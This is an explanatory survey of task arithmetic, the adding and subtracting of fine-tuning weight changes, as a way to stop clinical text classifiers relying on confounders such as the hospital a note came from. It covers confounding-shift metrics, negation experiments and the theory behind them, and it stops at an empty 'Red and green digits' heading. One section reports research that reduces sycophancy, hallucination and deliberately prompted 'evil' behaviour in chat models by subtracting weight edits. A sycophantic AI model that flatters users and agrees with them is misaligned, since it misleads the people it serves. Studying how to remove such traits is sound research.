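# Task arithmetic on model weights and soft prompts to reduce reliance on confounders

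## Why do classifiers rely on confounders, and how is that reliance measured?

Task arithmetic edits a neural network by adding or subtracting the changes that training made to its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Fine-tuning, or training a pretrained model further on examples of one task, changes the weights slightly. Researchers call the difference (weights after minus weights before) a task vector, which they can store, multiply by some factor, and add to a model or subtract from it. One proposed use is to correct a classifier that bases its answers on something irrelevant, by training a copy of the model to predict that irrelevant thing and subtracting the resulting vector.

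Task arithmetic also works with two common methods that take less compute than fine-tuning every weight of a large model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and learns each weight change as the product of two small matrices. Prompt tuning freezes the whole model and learns a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors placed before the input embeddings, which are the vectors the model converts the text into.

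### A model that recognises the hospital

Good clinical data are scarce, so people who want to train a classifier on medical notes often pool notes from several hospitals. Ding (2024), in *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*, shows the danger with invented counts for two of them:

| | Training: positive | Training: negative | Test: positive | Test: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
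| Hospital A | 20 | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Hospital B | 300 | 300 | 8 | 72 |

In the training notes, half of Hospital B's cases are positive, compared with a tenth of Hospital A's. Notes from the two hospitals also look different. Ding mentions section headers and local dialect; Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, mention acronyms characteristic of one site. A model can reduce its training error by learning the words that describe the condition, or by learning the headers and acronyms that identify the hospital and leaning towards "positive" when they indicate Hospital B. Ordinary training rewards both, so the model usually learns a mixture. In the test notes, the two hospitals' rates are swapped, so whatever the model learned from the headers and acronyms pushes it towards wrong answers.

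The hospital is a confounder here, a variable Z that influences both the input text X and the label Y (X ← Z → Y). Its influence on the label need not be medical. In an example from Tan and colleagues, one site supplies notes selected because they were likely to mention substance abuse, and that selection alone gives the site a high positive rate. When the site starts sending notes from routine care, the rate drops and the classifier overestimates it.

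Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, use a bit of regression algebra that helps to show where the reliance comes from. Suppose the truth is

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + ε

where x is some feature of the text, and suppose the confounder is itself related to that feature by z = δ₀ + δ₁x + τ (ε and τ are noise). A model that never sees z has to explain y with x alone. Substitute the second equation into the first and the coefficient on x comes out as β₁ + β₂δ₁, when it should have been β₁. The excess, β₂δ₁, is the omitted-variable bias, and the thing to notice is that it is a product: the strength of the link between confounder and label, times the strength of the link between confounder and text. If either is zero, the bias goes away. A large neural network is not a linear regression, of course, but the algebra does suggest where to intervene. One can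 rebalance the training data so that the hospital no longer predicts the label, or one can change the model so that it no longer uses the hospital's traces in the text. Subtracting a vector trained on the confounder is an attempt to change the model.

### Confounding shift and α

A classifier that relies on the link between hospital and label loses little accuracy, and may even gain some, as long as that link stays the same. Its accuracy can fall when the probability of the label given the confounder, P(Y|Z), differs between training and test data, which Landeiro and Culotta call confounding shift. When the confounder is the source of the data, the usual name is provenance shift. Landeiro and Culotta give the example of a classifier that predicts from tweets whether someone smokes. If 90% of the women and 50% of the men in the training data smoke, the classifier learns to treat words typical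 of women as evidence of smoking. It then performs badly on a population in which 10% of the women smoke.

They give two reasons to expect this in practice. First, labelling is expensive, so training sets are small and can contain a link between Z and Y by chance. Second, the link can change over time, and even reverse completely. In the 2016 paper *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of Canadian members of parliament from their speeches, with government or opposition status as the confounder. Every Liberal sat on the government side in the 36th Parliament, but none did in the 39th, when the Conservatives governed.

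To put a number on the shift, Ding uses the ratio

α = P(Y=1 | Z=1) / P(Y=1 | Z=0)

and compares its value in training with its value at test time. With Hospital B as Z=1, the table above has α = 0.5/0.1 = 5 in training and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in the test. A value of 1 means that the confounder carries no information about the label. Because α is a ratio, distances make sense on a logarithmic scale, where 5 and 0.2 lie equally far from 1 on opposite sides. The definition only works when both label and confounder take two values.

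A simpler example than Ding's table, and a useful one for understanding most of the experiments, has half the labels positive and half the examples in each group. If α = 5, the positive rate is 5/6 for Z=1 and 1/6 for Z=0, because the two rates must average one half and the first is five times the second. A classifier that ignores the note and answers "positive" for Z=1 and "negative" for Z=0 is then right 83% of the time. On data with α = 0.2, the same classifier is right only 17% of the time, well below chance. In general, its accuracy is α/(1+α).

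Real classifiers do not see Z directly and have to infer it from the text. Tan and colleagues write this as a decomposition. Take the parts of a note that have no connection with the label except through the hospital, such as the headers, and call them H. Then

P(Y | H) = Σ P(Y | Z) · P(Z | H), summed over the values of Z.

Suppose the headers identify the hospital as Z=1 with 95% certainty. At α = 5, the headers alone give a probability of 0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6 = 0.80 that the note is positive. In new data with α = 0.2, the correct probability would be 0.20. The error arises because P(Y|Z) has changed, even though the headers still identify the hospital equally well and P(Z|H) is the same.

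Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers on three text collections, with positive rates of roughly 20% in one source and 80% in the other, and tracked accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup during training. That accuracy was high almost from the start on test data with the same α as the training data, but it rose slowly or fell on data with the link between source and label reversed. Stopping early would not have helped much, because even the best checkpoint for the reversed data did not do nearly as well there as on test data with the original α.

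### What it costs in practice

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made an early and unusually clear measurement of this reliance in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained classifiers on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did (an α of about 28). They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive image ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images pooled from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a network in Indiana.

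The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so Indiana's images were no harder for it than those from the hospitals it was trained on. The pooled test was too easy because telling the two hospitals apart raised the score so much. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital, without looking at the images, scores 0.861, and a network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from either site.

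Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by building cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that kept overall pneumonia prevalence fixed and varied only how it was divided between the two hospitals. When prevalence was equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the two original hospitals. When prevalence differed tenfold, the model scored higher at those two hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the prevalence gap itself hurts generalization, though they concede that they could not fully assess what else differed between the hospitals.

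*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024), a broader survey, suggests that losses of this size are common. It tested models trained on X-rays, CT scans, heart traces, lung sounds and discharge summaries, using 13 datasets, including external ones. The average AUC was 0.87 on data from the original source and 0.68 on external data. For predicting readmission from discharge summaries, AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.58.

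It is harder to say how much of that loss comes from shortcuts, because hospitals differ in patients, equipment and labelling practice all at once. Ong Ly and colleagues investigated this by scrambling each record (the pixels of an image, the words and letters of a summary) and training new models on the scrambled data. Doctors could not read the scrambled records, but the models still averaged 0.73 on those from the original source. On scrambled data from other sources, they averaged 0.52, about chance. The records therefore contain a signal that is useful only at the source where they were collected. It is reasonable to infer that a model trained on intact records relies on this signal to the same degree, but the experiment does not measure that directly.

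### Testing under a controlled shift

Data from different hospitals can differ in many ways at once, so researchers resample a single dataset to change only the link between confounder and label. Landeiro and Culotta (2016) selected examples so that P(Y=1|Z=1), where Y is the label and Z the confounder, had one fixed value in the training set and another in the test set. They kept the overall share of positives and of each confounder group the same in both sets, and changed no labels. They varied P(Y=1|Z=1) between 0.1 and 0.9 in each set and drew five splits for every pair of values. One task was to tell New York from Los Angeles Twitter users, with gender as the confounder, and another was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with horror as the confounding genre. In one of their datasets, accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as the mismatch between training and test grew.

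Ding restates the procedure in terms of α. The model is trained once on a training set with a fixed α, then evaluated on a series of test sets with different values of α, such as 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8. An extreme α requires a specific mix of examples, and a hospital with few positive notes soon runs out of positives, so Ding also offers a version that lets the overall shares of positives and of sources vary. Tan and colleagues built a software package for these experiments, DeconDTN-Toolkit, which automates the sampling. It also keeps all of a patient's notes in the same subset, so that a model cannot score well by recognising a patient from the training set. Their own tests split both label and source evenly and vary α from 0.1 to 10.

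Most of the studies on subtracting confounders score each test set by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier gives every note a raw score for each label, called a logit, which a standard formula turns into a probability. The notes are then ranked from most to least likely to be positive. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of the notes so far that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives found so far. The curve plots precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores the share of positives in the data, so 0.5 when half the labels are positive. Ding prefers AUPRC to AUC because it separates models better when positives are rare. But if the share of positives varies between test sets, AUPRC will change for that reason too, which is a reason to hold the share fixed wherever the data allow it.

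Two numbers then summarise the series of test sets. The reciprocal-α score is the AUPRC where α at test time is one divided by α in training: train at 5, test at 0.2. Ding calls this the worst case, though it is a convention, and an α further out would be a harsher test. The absolute slope comes from fitting a straight line,

AUPRC = β₀ + β · log₁₀(α at test time)

and taking the size of β without its sign. Zero means that the shift makes no difference. In a sample result that Ding prints, for a model trained at α = 0.2, β is −0.149. Between α = 0.2 and α = 5 that line loses about 0.21 of AUPRC.

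A model that used only the confounder, ranking notes by their source, would have an AUPRC of about 0.80 at the training α of 5 and about 0.34 at an α of 0.2, assuming balanced data and ties broken at random. Its AUPRC falls by 0.33 for every tenfold decrease in α. A classifier with a slope near 0.3 therefore behaves much like one that uses only the hospital a note came from.

Tan and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the relationship between log α and accuracy on the worst subgroup well in three datasets, with log α accounting for 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation. Accuracy on in-distribution data poorly predicted how well a given training run would perform under distribution shift. They measured accuracy rather than AUPRC and trained in only one direction of α, so their support for the slope as other studies use it is a little indirect.

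The bigger problem with the slope is that a useless model can have a good one. If a model ranks examples at random, changing the confounder can't make the ranking any worse, so the line is flat. Ding warns about this, and *When Prompts Interact* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The paper compares several ways of subtracting one soft prompt from another, including one that trains the prompts on a linear approximation of the model. On hospital records from the MIMIC database, this method had a slope of 0.010 after training at α = 0.2, which looks almost perfectly robust. But its average AUPRC over the range of test sets was 0.526, close to the 0.5 expected from random ranking when half the labels are positive, so it had learned almost nothing. On Amazon product reviews, the same method had a similar slope, 0.012, but an average AUPRC of 0.863.

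The reciprocal-α score does not reveal the problem either. On the MIMIC records, the near-random method scored 0.511 at the reciprocal α, while a method with ordinarily trained prompts scored 0.413. The ordinary method relied on the confounder, and such a model can score below chance when the link between confounder and label reverses. Only the average over all the test sets put the ordinary method ahead, by 0.565 to 0.526, and both averages are too low for hospital use.

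## How does adding or subtracting fine-tuning changes alter a model?

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors as a general way to edit a model after training. With θ_pre for the pretrained weights and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning on some task, the task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

with the subtraction done weight by weight. Anyone who has τ can apply it to a model θ of the same design:

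θ_new = θ + λτ

The scaling factor λ sets how far the weights move. For the pretrained model, λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, λ = 0 changes nothing, and a value in between stops partway. Ilharco and colleagues studied three operations:

- Addition combines skills in one model: θ_pre + λ(τ_A + τ_B).
- Negation weakens a skill: θ_pre − λτ_A.
- Analogy estimates a vector for a task D that has little or no labelled data. If A is to B as C is to D, then τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A).

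Suppose a model has only three weights, and someone fine-tunes one copy on task A and another on task B:

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fine-tuned on A | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Task vector A | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Fine-tuned on B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Task vector B | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| A and B added, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| A subtracted, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
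| A subtracted, λ = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.15 |

Fine-tuning on A raised w₁ from 1.0 to 1.4, so subtracting that change from the original weight gives 0.6, a value no training run produced. Subtraction relies on the assumption that if moving the weights one way makes the model better at A, moving them the other way makes it worse at A. Adding changes can cause problems when they move a weight in opposite directions. Training on A lowered the third weight and training on B raised it, so adding both changes leaves it at 0.0, which neither training run produced.

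The arithmetic makes sense only if w₁ plays the same role in every model involved. Ilharco and colleagues therefore combined only models with the same architecture and the same pretrained starting weights. They also chose models that need no new parameters for a new task. For images, they used CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions of the possible classes, so a new task needs only new descriptions.

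### Several classifiers in one model

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks: recognising cars, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes and two kinds of satellite image. They then added the vectors together. Models built from two vectors reached, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned for each task alone. The best model built from all eight reached 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a model trained on the eight tasks jointly. Joint training is more accurate, but it has to start again whenever someone adds a task.

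A λ between 0.3 and 0.5 was close to the best in many of these sums, so each task received only 30% to 50% of the change that its own training had made. This was enough, possibly because the vectors are nearly at right angles to each other unless the tasks are alike. Addition also worked, with more variation, for language models that other people had fine-tuned and published, and pairs of them kept 96.7% of their performance.

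Combining models in this way has since become common. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe it as a mainstream part of language-model development. They note that it has its own software toolkits and that merged models have topped public leaderboards.

Analogies brought smaller gains. In one experiment, the aim was to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data, using labelled Amazon reviews and unlabelled text from both sites:

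τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, language) − τ(Amazon, language)

The "language" vectors come from training the model on the raw text of each site. For a mid-sized model, accuracy on Yelp rose from 92.3% with Amazon training alone to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% for a model trained on Yelp labels. With the sites reversed, accuracy on Amazon rose from 90.8% to 92.7%, compared with 93.2% for a model trained on Amazon labels. The last term of the formula subtracts the traces of a data source from a classifier trained on that source, much like removing the traces of a hospital from a classifier trained on its data. But the formula also adds the language vector of the new source, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the subtraction.

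### Forgetting one task and keeping another

It is easy to make a model forget a task by wrecking the whole model. To show that an edit is more precise than that, one needs a control task, something the model could do before and should still do afterwards. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted each of the eight vectors in turn from the pretrained CLIP and used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, as the control. Their largest model gave these average accuracies:

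| | Task to forget | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its error on the task to be forgotten, reduced accuracy on that task the most but also destroyed most of the model's accuracy on ImageNet. A random vector that moved each layer's weights as far as the task vector would at the same λ led to the same ImageNet accuracy as the task vector, but it hardly affected the task to be forgotten. The forgetting therefore depends on the direction of the task vector, not just the size of the change.

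The rule for choosing λ guarantees that the loss on ImageNet is small. Ilharco and colleagues tried 21 values from 0 to 1 and took the highest one that kept at least 95% of the pretrained model's accuracy on the control task. Their result therefore shows how much forgetting is possible within a limit on that loss set beforehand. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), a study of robot controllers, instead takes the smallest λ at which the robot never succeeds at the unwanted skill. It then tests the control skills to measure the damage that accompanies complete forgetting. Numbers from the two kinds of study are not comparable unless one knows which rule produced them.

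The drop in accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell from 68.3% to 50.8% on scenes and from 76.4% to 2.7% on handwritten digits. A model that had forgotten how to tell digits apart would still be right about 10% of the time by guessing, so a model that scores 2.7% must still be responding to the digit, but in a way that leads it away from the correct answer. This makes no difference to someone who wants to disable digit recognition, but it matters to someone who wants a classifier to ignore a hospital, because too much subtraction could bias the classifier against the hospital.

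Subtracting a fine-tuning vector, or negation, worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had improved accuracy a lot. When the improvement was small, the vector gave a less clear direction and subtracting it had less effect. For example, fine-tuning brought only small gains in recognising celebrities, and subtracting that vector was less effective than subtracting one for reading text in images. Ilharco and colleagues acknowledge that the more strongly a model already shows a behaviour, the harder it is to remove by negation. In such cases, they suggest moving the weights only part of the way towards a model trained by gradient ascent, which gave a better trade-off than negation in their tests.

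### What a second control task reveals

In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), Park and Cho use the same eight tasks to try to transfer a task from one model to another with unrelated weights. They show a model a few hundred to several thousand images from a task, along with the class names, and record how fine-tuning changed the similarity between each image and each class name. The resulting table has the same shape for every model. To remove the task from a second model, they solve for a change to its last layer that produces the opposite shift in similarities.

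Across 240 combinations of models and tasks, subtracting the fine-tuning changes at strength λ = 1 lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by 35.2 points. Accuracy also fell by 6.7 points on ImageNet and 4.5 points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. At λ = 0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the unwanted task, 1.7 on ImageNet and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. Halving the strength thus kept about two thirds of the forgetting and caused about a quarter of the damage. When Park and Cho raised λ well past 1, the last eight points of forgetting came with a 25-point loss on the control.

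These figures are for edits carried between models, so they say little about ordinary negation. Park and Cho also ran the ordinary kind, subtracting a model's own task vector from its own weights at λ = 1:

| Within one model | Task to forget | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.33% | 76.95% | 71.50% |
| Ordinary weight subtraction | 28.23% | 63.51% | 69.95% |
| Park and Cho's edit of the last layer | 22.07% | 74.28% | 67.30% |

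Ordinary subtraction lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points on ImageNet but by 13.4 on CIFAR-100. With ImageNet as the only control, the 95% rule would not have caught the larger loss, because the edited models averaged 69.95 on ImageNet, above the cutoff of 67.9 (95% of 71.50). For comparison, Park and Cho tested a method for moving weight changes between models of the same architecture. It had a similar effect, lowering accuracy by 16.3 points on CIFAR-100 and less than one on ImageNet.

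This result calls for some caution because Park and Cho were promoting a rival method and ran everything at a fixed λ. Someone who checked CIFAR-100 while choosing λ would have settled on a smaller value. Still, the result weakens the claim that negation preserves a model's other abilities, and it may preserve only those that researchers measured.

### Removing toxicity from a language model

Removing toxic writing is harder than removing digit recognition, because the model must still be able to write. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on online comments with high toxicity scores, until 57% of the texts it generated were toxic, and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. They then generated 1,000 texts from a provocative opening and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. The toxic share fell from 4.8% with the original model to 0.8%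 after the subtraction.

As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is how poorly a model predicts real text (lower is better). It rose from 16.4 to 16.9, again the most they allowed, because they chose the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. Fine-tuning the model on non-toxic comments instead did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic texts and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtraction helped smaller models less. In GPT-2 Small, it only reduced the toxic share from 3.7% to 2.5%.

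Perplexity on Wikipedia is a narrow check, since a model can write fluently and still have lost some ability to reason. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B, on a broader set of control tasks covering mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and questions in several languages. Ordinary negation reduced toxicity from 51.4 to 17.3 on one benchmark, but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on another. The average score on the control tasks fell from 35.9 to 31.5, with the largest loss in reasoning (39.0 to 30.1).

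Damirchi and colleagues attribute the drop in control scores to the part of the toxicity vector that is unrelated to toxicity. Any fine-tuning on text also changes how a model handles text in general, and subtracting the vector subtracts that change too. They therefore compared the toxicity vector with vectors from seven unrelated fine-tuned models, removed the directions it shared with them, and subtracted only what was left. Toxicity on the two benchmarks fell to 5.9 and 32.1, and the control averages stayed at 34.2 or above. Control scores also fell less when they used more unrelated models to find the shared directions, which supports their explanation.

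### Sycophancy and other traits

Researchers have since tried negation on many unwanted behaviours. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, list untruthful answers, hallucination and social bias alongside toxicity. One of the more detailed comparisons is by Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, who tested two chat models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They prompted the models to behave in a malicious way ("evil"), to invent facts, or to be sycophantic, meaning to flatter users and agree with them. A second language model scored how strongly each trait showed in the answers. With ordinary task vectors, the scores before and after subtraction were:

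| Trait | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 69.9 | 24.5 |
| Hallucination | 97.5 | 26.0 | 79.9 | 33.7 |
| Sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 64.7 | 10.5 |

These reductions are large, even though the models were instructed to misbehave. No single subtraction lowered accuracy by more than 1.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or 1.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Perin and colleagues did not tune λ for subtraction. They chose the value that most strengthened each trait while keeping the answers coherent, then reversed its sign.

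Subtracting all three vectors from Llama at once lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems from 77.1% to 32.9%, a loss of 44 points, although the three separate subtractions had lowered it by only about 3 points in total. General knowledge fell from 68.3% to 59.6%. Hallucination, which had fallen to 26.0 when its vector was subtracted alone, rose again to 44.7, while sycophancy fell further, to 6.2. One cannot predict the combined effect of several subtractions from their separate effects, which matters for anyone who hopes to remove the influence of hospital, scanner type and patient sex from the same classifier.

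Perin and colleagues' own method needs no fine-tuning. They run the model on prompts that bring out a trait and prompts that suppress it, take the average difference in its internal activations, and calculate a simple weight change that pushes the activations in that direction. Subtracting three of these changes at once left Llama's general knowledge and mathematics intact. But an edit for one trait could also change another. In Qwen, subtracting the hallucination edit reduced the "evil" score from 69.9 to 0.02, slightly below the 0.17 reached by subtracting the "evil" edit itself. This spillover may be welcome when both traits are bad, but it would be harmful if one of them were worth keeping.

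They also checked whether the effects carried over to different tests, where the changes were more modest. On questions where the user states an opinion first, subtracting the sycophancy edit from Llama reduced agreement from 95.3% to 92.1% for opinions about language research, from 91.2% to 88.2% for philosophy and from 83.5% to 75.3% for politics. On the original prompts, the same edit had reduced the sycophancy score from 92.1 to 14.6, but the two tests measure different things, so the sizes are not strictly comparable. These results are for Perin and colleagues' edit and don't show how well ordinary task vectors would have transferred.

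Editing the weights can also reduce a trait without subtracting a task vector. Noël reports in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* that sycophancy depends mainly on one weight matrix in ten of eleven open models, and that shrinking the strongest direction in that matrix makes the model less sycophantic. If that is right, a task vector that changes weights throughout the model alters much more than it needs to in order to reduce sycophancy.

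### Why a confounder is a different kind of target

In the image experiments, the task to forget and the task to keep use different pictures, so researchers can check separately that accuracy falls on digits and holds on ImageNet. A clinical note contains both the symptoms and the hospital's section headers, and the classifier combines them into one probability, so there is no separate set of inputs on which the edit can change predictions freely. Reducing toxicity is an intermediate case because the model must still be able to write, and the results on LLaMA-2 suggest that even this requirement increases the side effects of subtraction.

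The starting point is different too. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted from a pretrained model, whereas someone correcting a diagnostic classifier subtracts from a model that has already learned the diagnosis:

θ_new = θ_pre + τ_diagnosis − λτ_hospital

The diagnosis vector contains some reliance on the hospital, which subtracting the hospital vector is meant to remove. But the hospital vector can also contain information about the diagnosis. When α = 5 and the notes are split evenly by label and by hospital, a model trained to name the hospital could be right 83% of the time from the diagnosis alone. It may therefore learn the symptoms during training, and subtracting its vector would then remove useful medical knowledge from the classifier.

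Success must also be measured differently. Low accuracy on digits proves that a model has lost digit recognition, but a diagnostic classifier doesn't predict the hospital, so the test is whether its predictions remain accurate when α changes. The 95% rule is a poor guide to this on data with the training α, because the hospital does help to predict the label there. A classifier that stops using the hospital should lose some accuracy on such data, and a rule that doesn't allow this loss would choose too small a λ.

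The three-weight model illustrates the difficulty. Let B be the diagnosis and A the hospital. The model fine-tuned on B has weights (1.0, 0.2, 0.1), and subtracting the hospital vector at λ = 1 gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The second weight, which only fine-tuning on the diagnosis changed, stays at 0.2. The third moves from 0.1 to 0.2, away from the value that fine-tuning on the diagnosis produced. Whether this makes the model worse at predicting the diagnosis depends on how it uses that weight when it processes a note.

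## When should subtraction remove one thing and leave the rest?

How strongly a model's output depends on each of its weights is something one can calculate. For an input x, the gradient g(x) lists how fast the output f changes as each weight moves away from its pretrained value. Multiplying every weight change by its entry in g(x) and adding up the products gives the first-order Taylor approximation of the edited model:

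f(x; θ_pre + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + τ·g(x)

If this were exact, the model would be linear in its weights, and task arithmetic would need little explanation. Two vectors applied together would give

f(x; θ_pre + λ_Aτ_A + λ_Bτ_B) = f(x; θ_pre) + λ_A τ_A·g(x) + λ_B τ_B·g(x)

Each vector would contribute the same amount whether or not the other was present, and subtracting a vector would remove exactly what adding it had contributed.

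Real networks multiply weights from successive layers, and the effects of changing those weights don't add up this way. Suppose the output of the three-weight model is w₁ × w₃, which is −0.2 before any fine-tuning. The changes from task A lower it by 0.22, and those from task B raise it by 0.30. If these effects added, both sets of changes together would raise the output by 0.08, but they give 1.4 × 0.0 = 0, a rise of 0.20.

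The nonlinear part of the network evidently matters in task arithmetic, so linearity can't fully explain why the method works. Researchers had suspected that it could, because the linear approximation improves as weight changes shrink, and fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested this on CLIP with the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues used. The test applied ordinary task vectors to the linear approximation instead of the real network, which would hardly have changed accuracy if linearity were the full explanation. With all eight vectors added, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1% for a smaller CLIP model and from 85.1% to 75.2% for the largest.

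### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic needs a different property, which they call weight disentanglement. Give each task t its own set of inputs D_t, with no input in two sets. A model is weight-disentangled if, for any scaling factors in the range of interest,

- on inputs from D_t, the model with all the vectors added gives the same output as the model with only λ_tτ_t added;
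- on inputs from none of the sets, it gives the same output as the pretrained model.

In other words, the digit vector changes the output only for pictures of digits. This change need not be linear in λ, nor an improvement, because the definition concerns only which inputs a vector affects.

Linearity alone does not guarantee the property. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) state in *Mastering Task Arithmetic* that a linear model with two tasks also needs τ_A·g(x) = 0 for every input x of task B, and τ_B·g(x) = 0 for every input x of task A. Without these conditions, the vectors' effects still add up, but each vector also changes the model's outputs on the other task's inputs.

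Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested how close CLIP comes to this property by measuring how often the predicted class for one task changes when they add the other task's vector. The prediction seldom changes near the pretrained weights, but it changes more often once both scaling factors exceed 1. This fits the earlier finding that sums of vectors work best with λ well below 1. The property seems to come from pretraining. Models that started from random weights averaged 48.5% accuracy after training on one task, but only 5.5% when the researchers added the eight vectors, about the same as before any training.

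### Training the linear approximation

The linear formula did worse at combining tasks, but it did better at forgetting them. This suggested training the approximation itself, so that the vectors suit it from the start. Researchers call this linearised fine-tuning. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, and with ordinary vectors put into the linear formula afterwards:

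| | Smaller CLIP | Largest CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| **Eight vectors added: average accuracy** | | |
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Linear formula applied afterwards | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5% | 88.5% |
| **One vector subtracted: accuracy left on its task** | | |
| Ordinary | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Linear formula applied afterwards | 14.8% | 12.1% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 10.9% | 7.9% |

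The subtractions follow the 95% rule, and ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same for all three methods. For the largest model, it was 72.5% with both ordinary and linearised fine-tuning. Linearised vectors therefore remove more of the unwanted task with nearly the same loss of ImageNet accuracy.

Linearised models are often a little less accurate on their own task than ordinary ones. The linearised soft prompts that learned almost nothing from the MIMIC records are a more extreme case of this. Linearised models are also slower, and Yoshida and colleagues estimate that computing their outputs takes two to three times as long. Their advantage may also be smaller for text, such as clinical notes. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, repeated the comparison on T5, a family of language models. For the largest T5 model they tried,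 the combined model's accuracy was 69.4% with linearised fine-tuning and 75.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. After subtraction, accuracy on the unwanted task was 41.4% with linearised vectors and 41.5% with ordinary ones, so linearising gained practically nothing.

### Tasks that resemble each other

Classifying cars has little to do with reading digits, but a hospital and a diagnosis may be strongly linked. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove what happens to related tasks in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* Each input is a string of tokens. For each task, tokens with a pattern μ count as evidence for the label +1, tokens with the opposite pattern −μ count as evidence for −1, and all other tokens are neutral. The more common of the two patterns determines the label.

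A single number, the cosine ρ between two tasks' patterns, then describes how the tasks are related. (Li and colleagues write ρ as α, which is unrelated to the α that measures confounding shift.) When ρ is positive, the tasks are "aligned" and evidence for one is also evidence for the other. The tasks are "contradictory" when ρ is negative and "irrelevant" to each other when it is zero.

The edited model has the weights θ_pre + τ₁ + λτ₂, which is the formula for correcting a diagnostic classifier with the minus sign moved into λ. Li and colleagues count the editing as successful unlearning if the error stays low on task 1 and is high on task 2. They prove that:

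- for irrelevant tasks, any λ of zero or below works, as long as it is not too large in size;
- for contradictory tasks, a negative λ works within limits that depend on ρ;
- for aligned tasks, λ can only lie between zero and a small positive number, and even this requires that ρ is not close to 1.

The guarantee for aligned tasks therefore does not cover subtraction. A model trained only on task 1 may be poor at task 2, and adding only a little of the second vector leaves it poor. The result for irrelevant tasks already holds at λ = 0, where nothing is subtracted, so it shows that subtraction is safe for those tasks but not that it removes anything the model had learned.

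By contrast, adding vectors can produce a model that is good at both tasks if the tasks are irrelevant to each other or aligned, but no λ achieves this if they are contradictory. All these results still hold when a product of two very thin matrices (rank 1) replaces each weight change, which gives some theoretical support for doing the arithmetic with LoRA.

### Red and green digits

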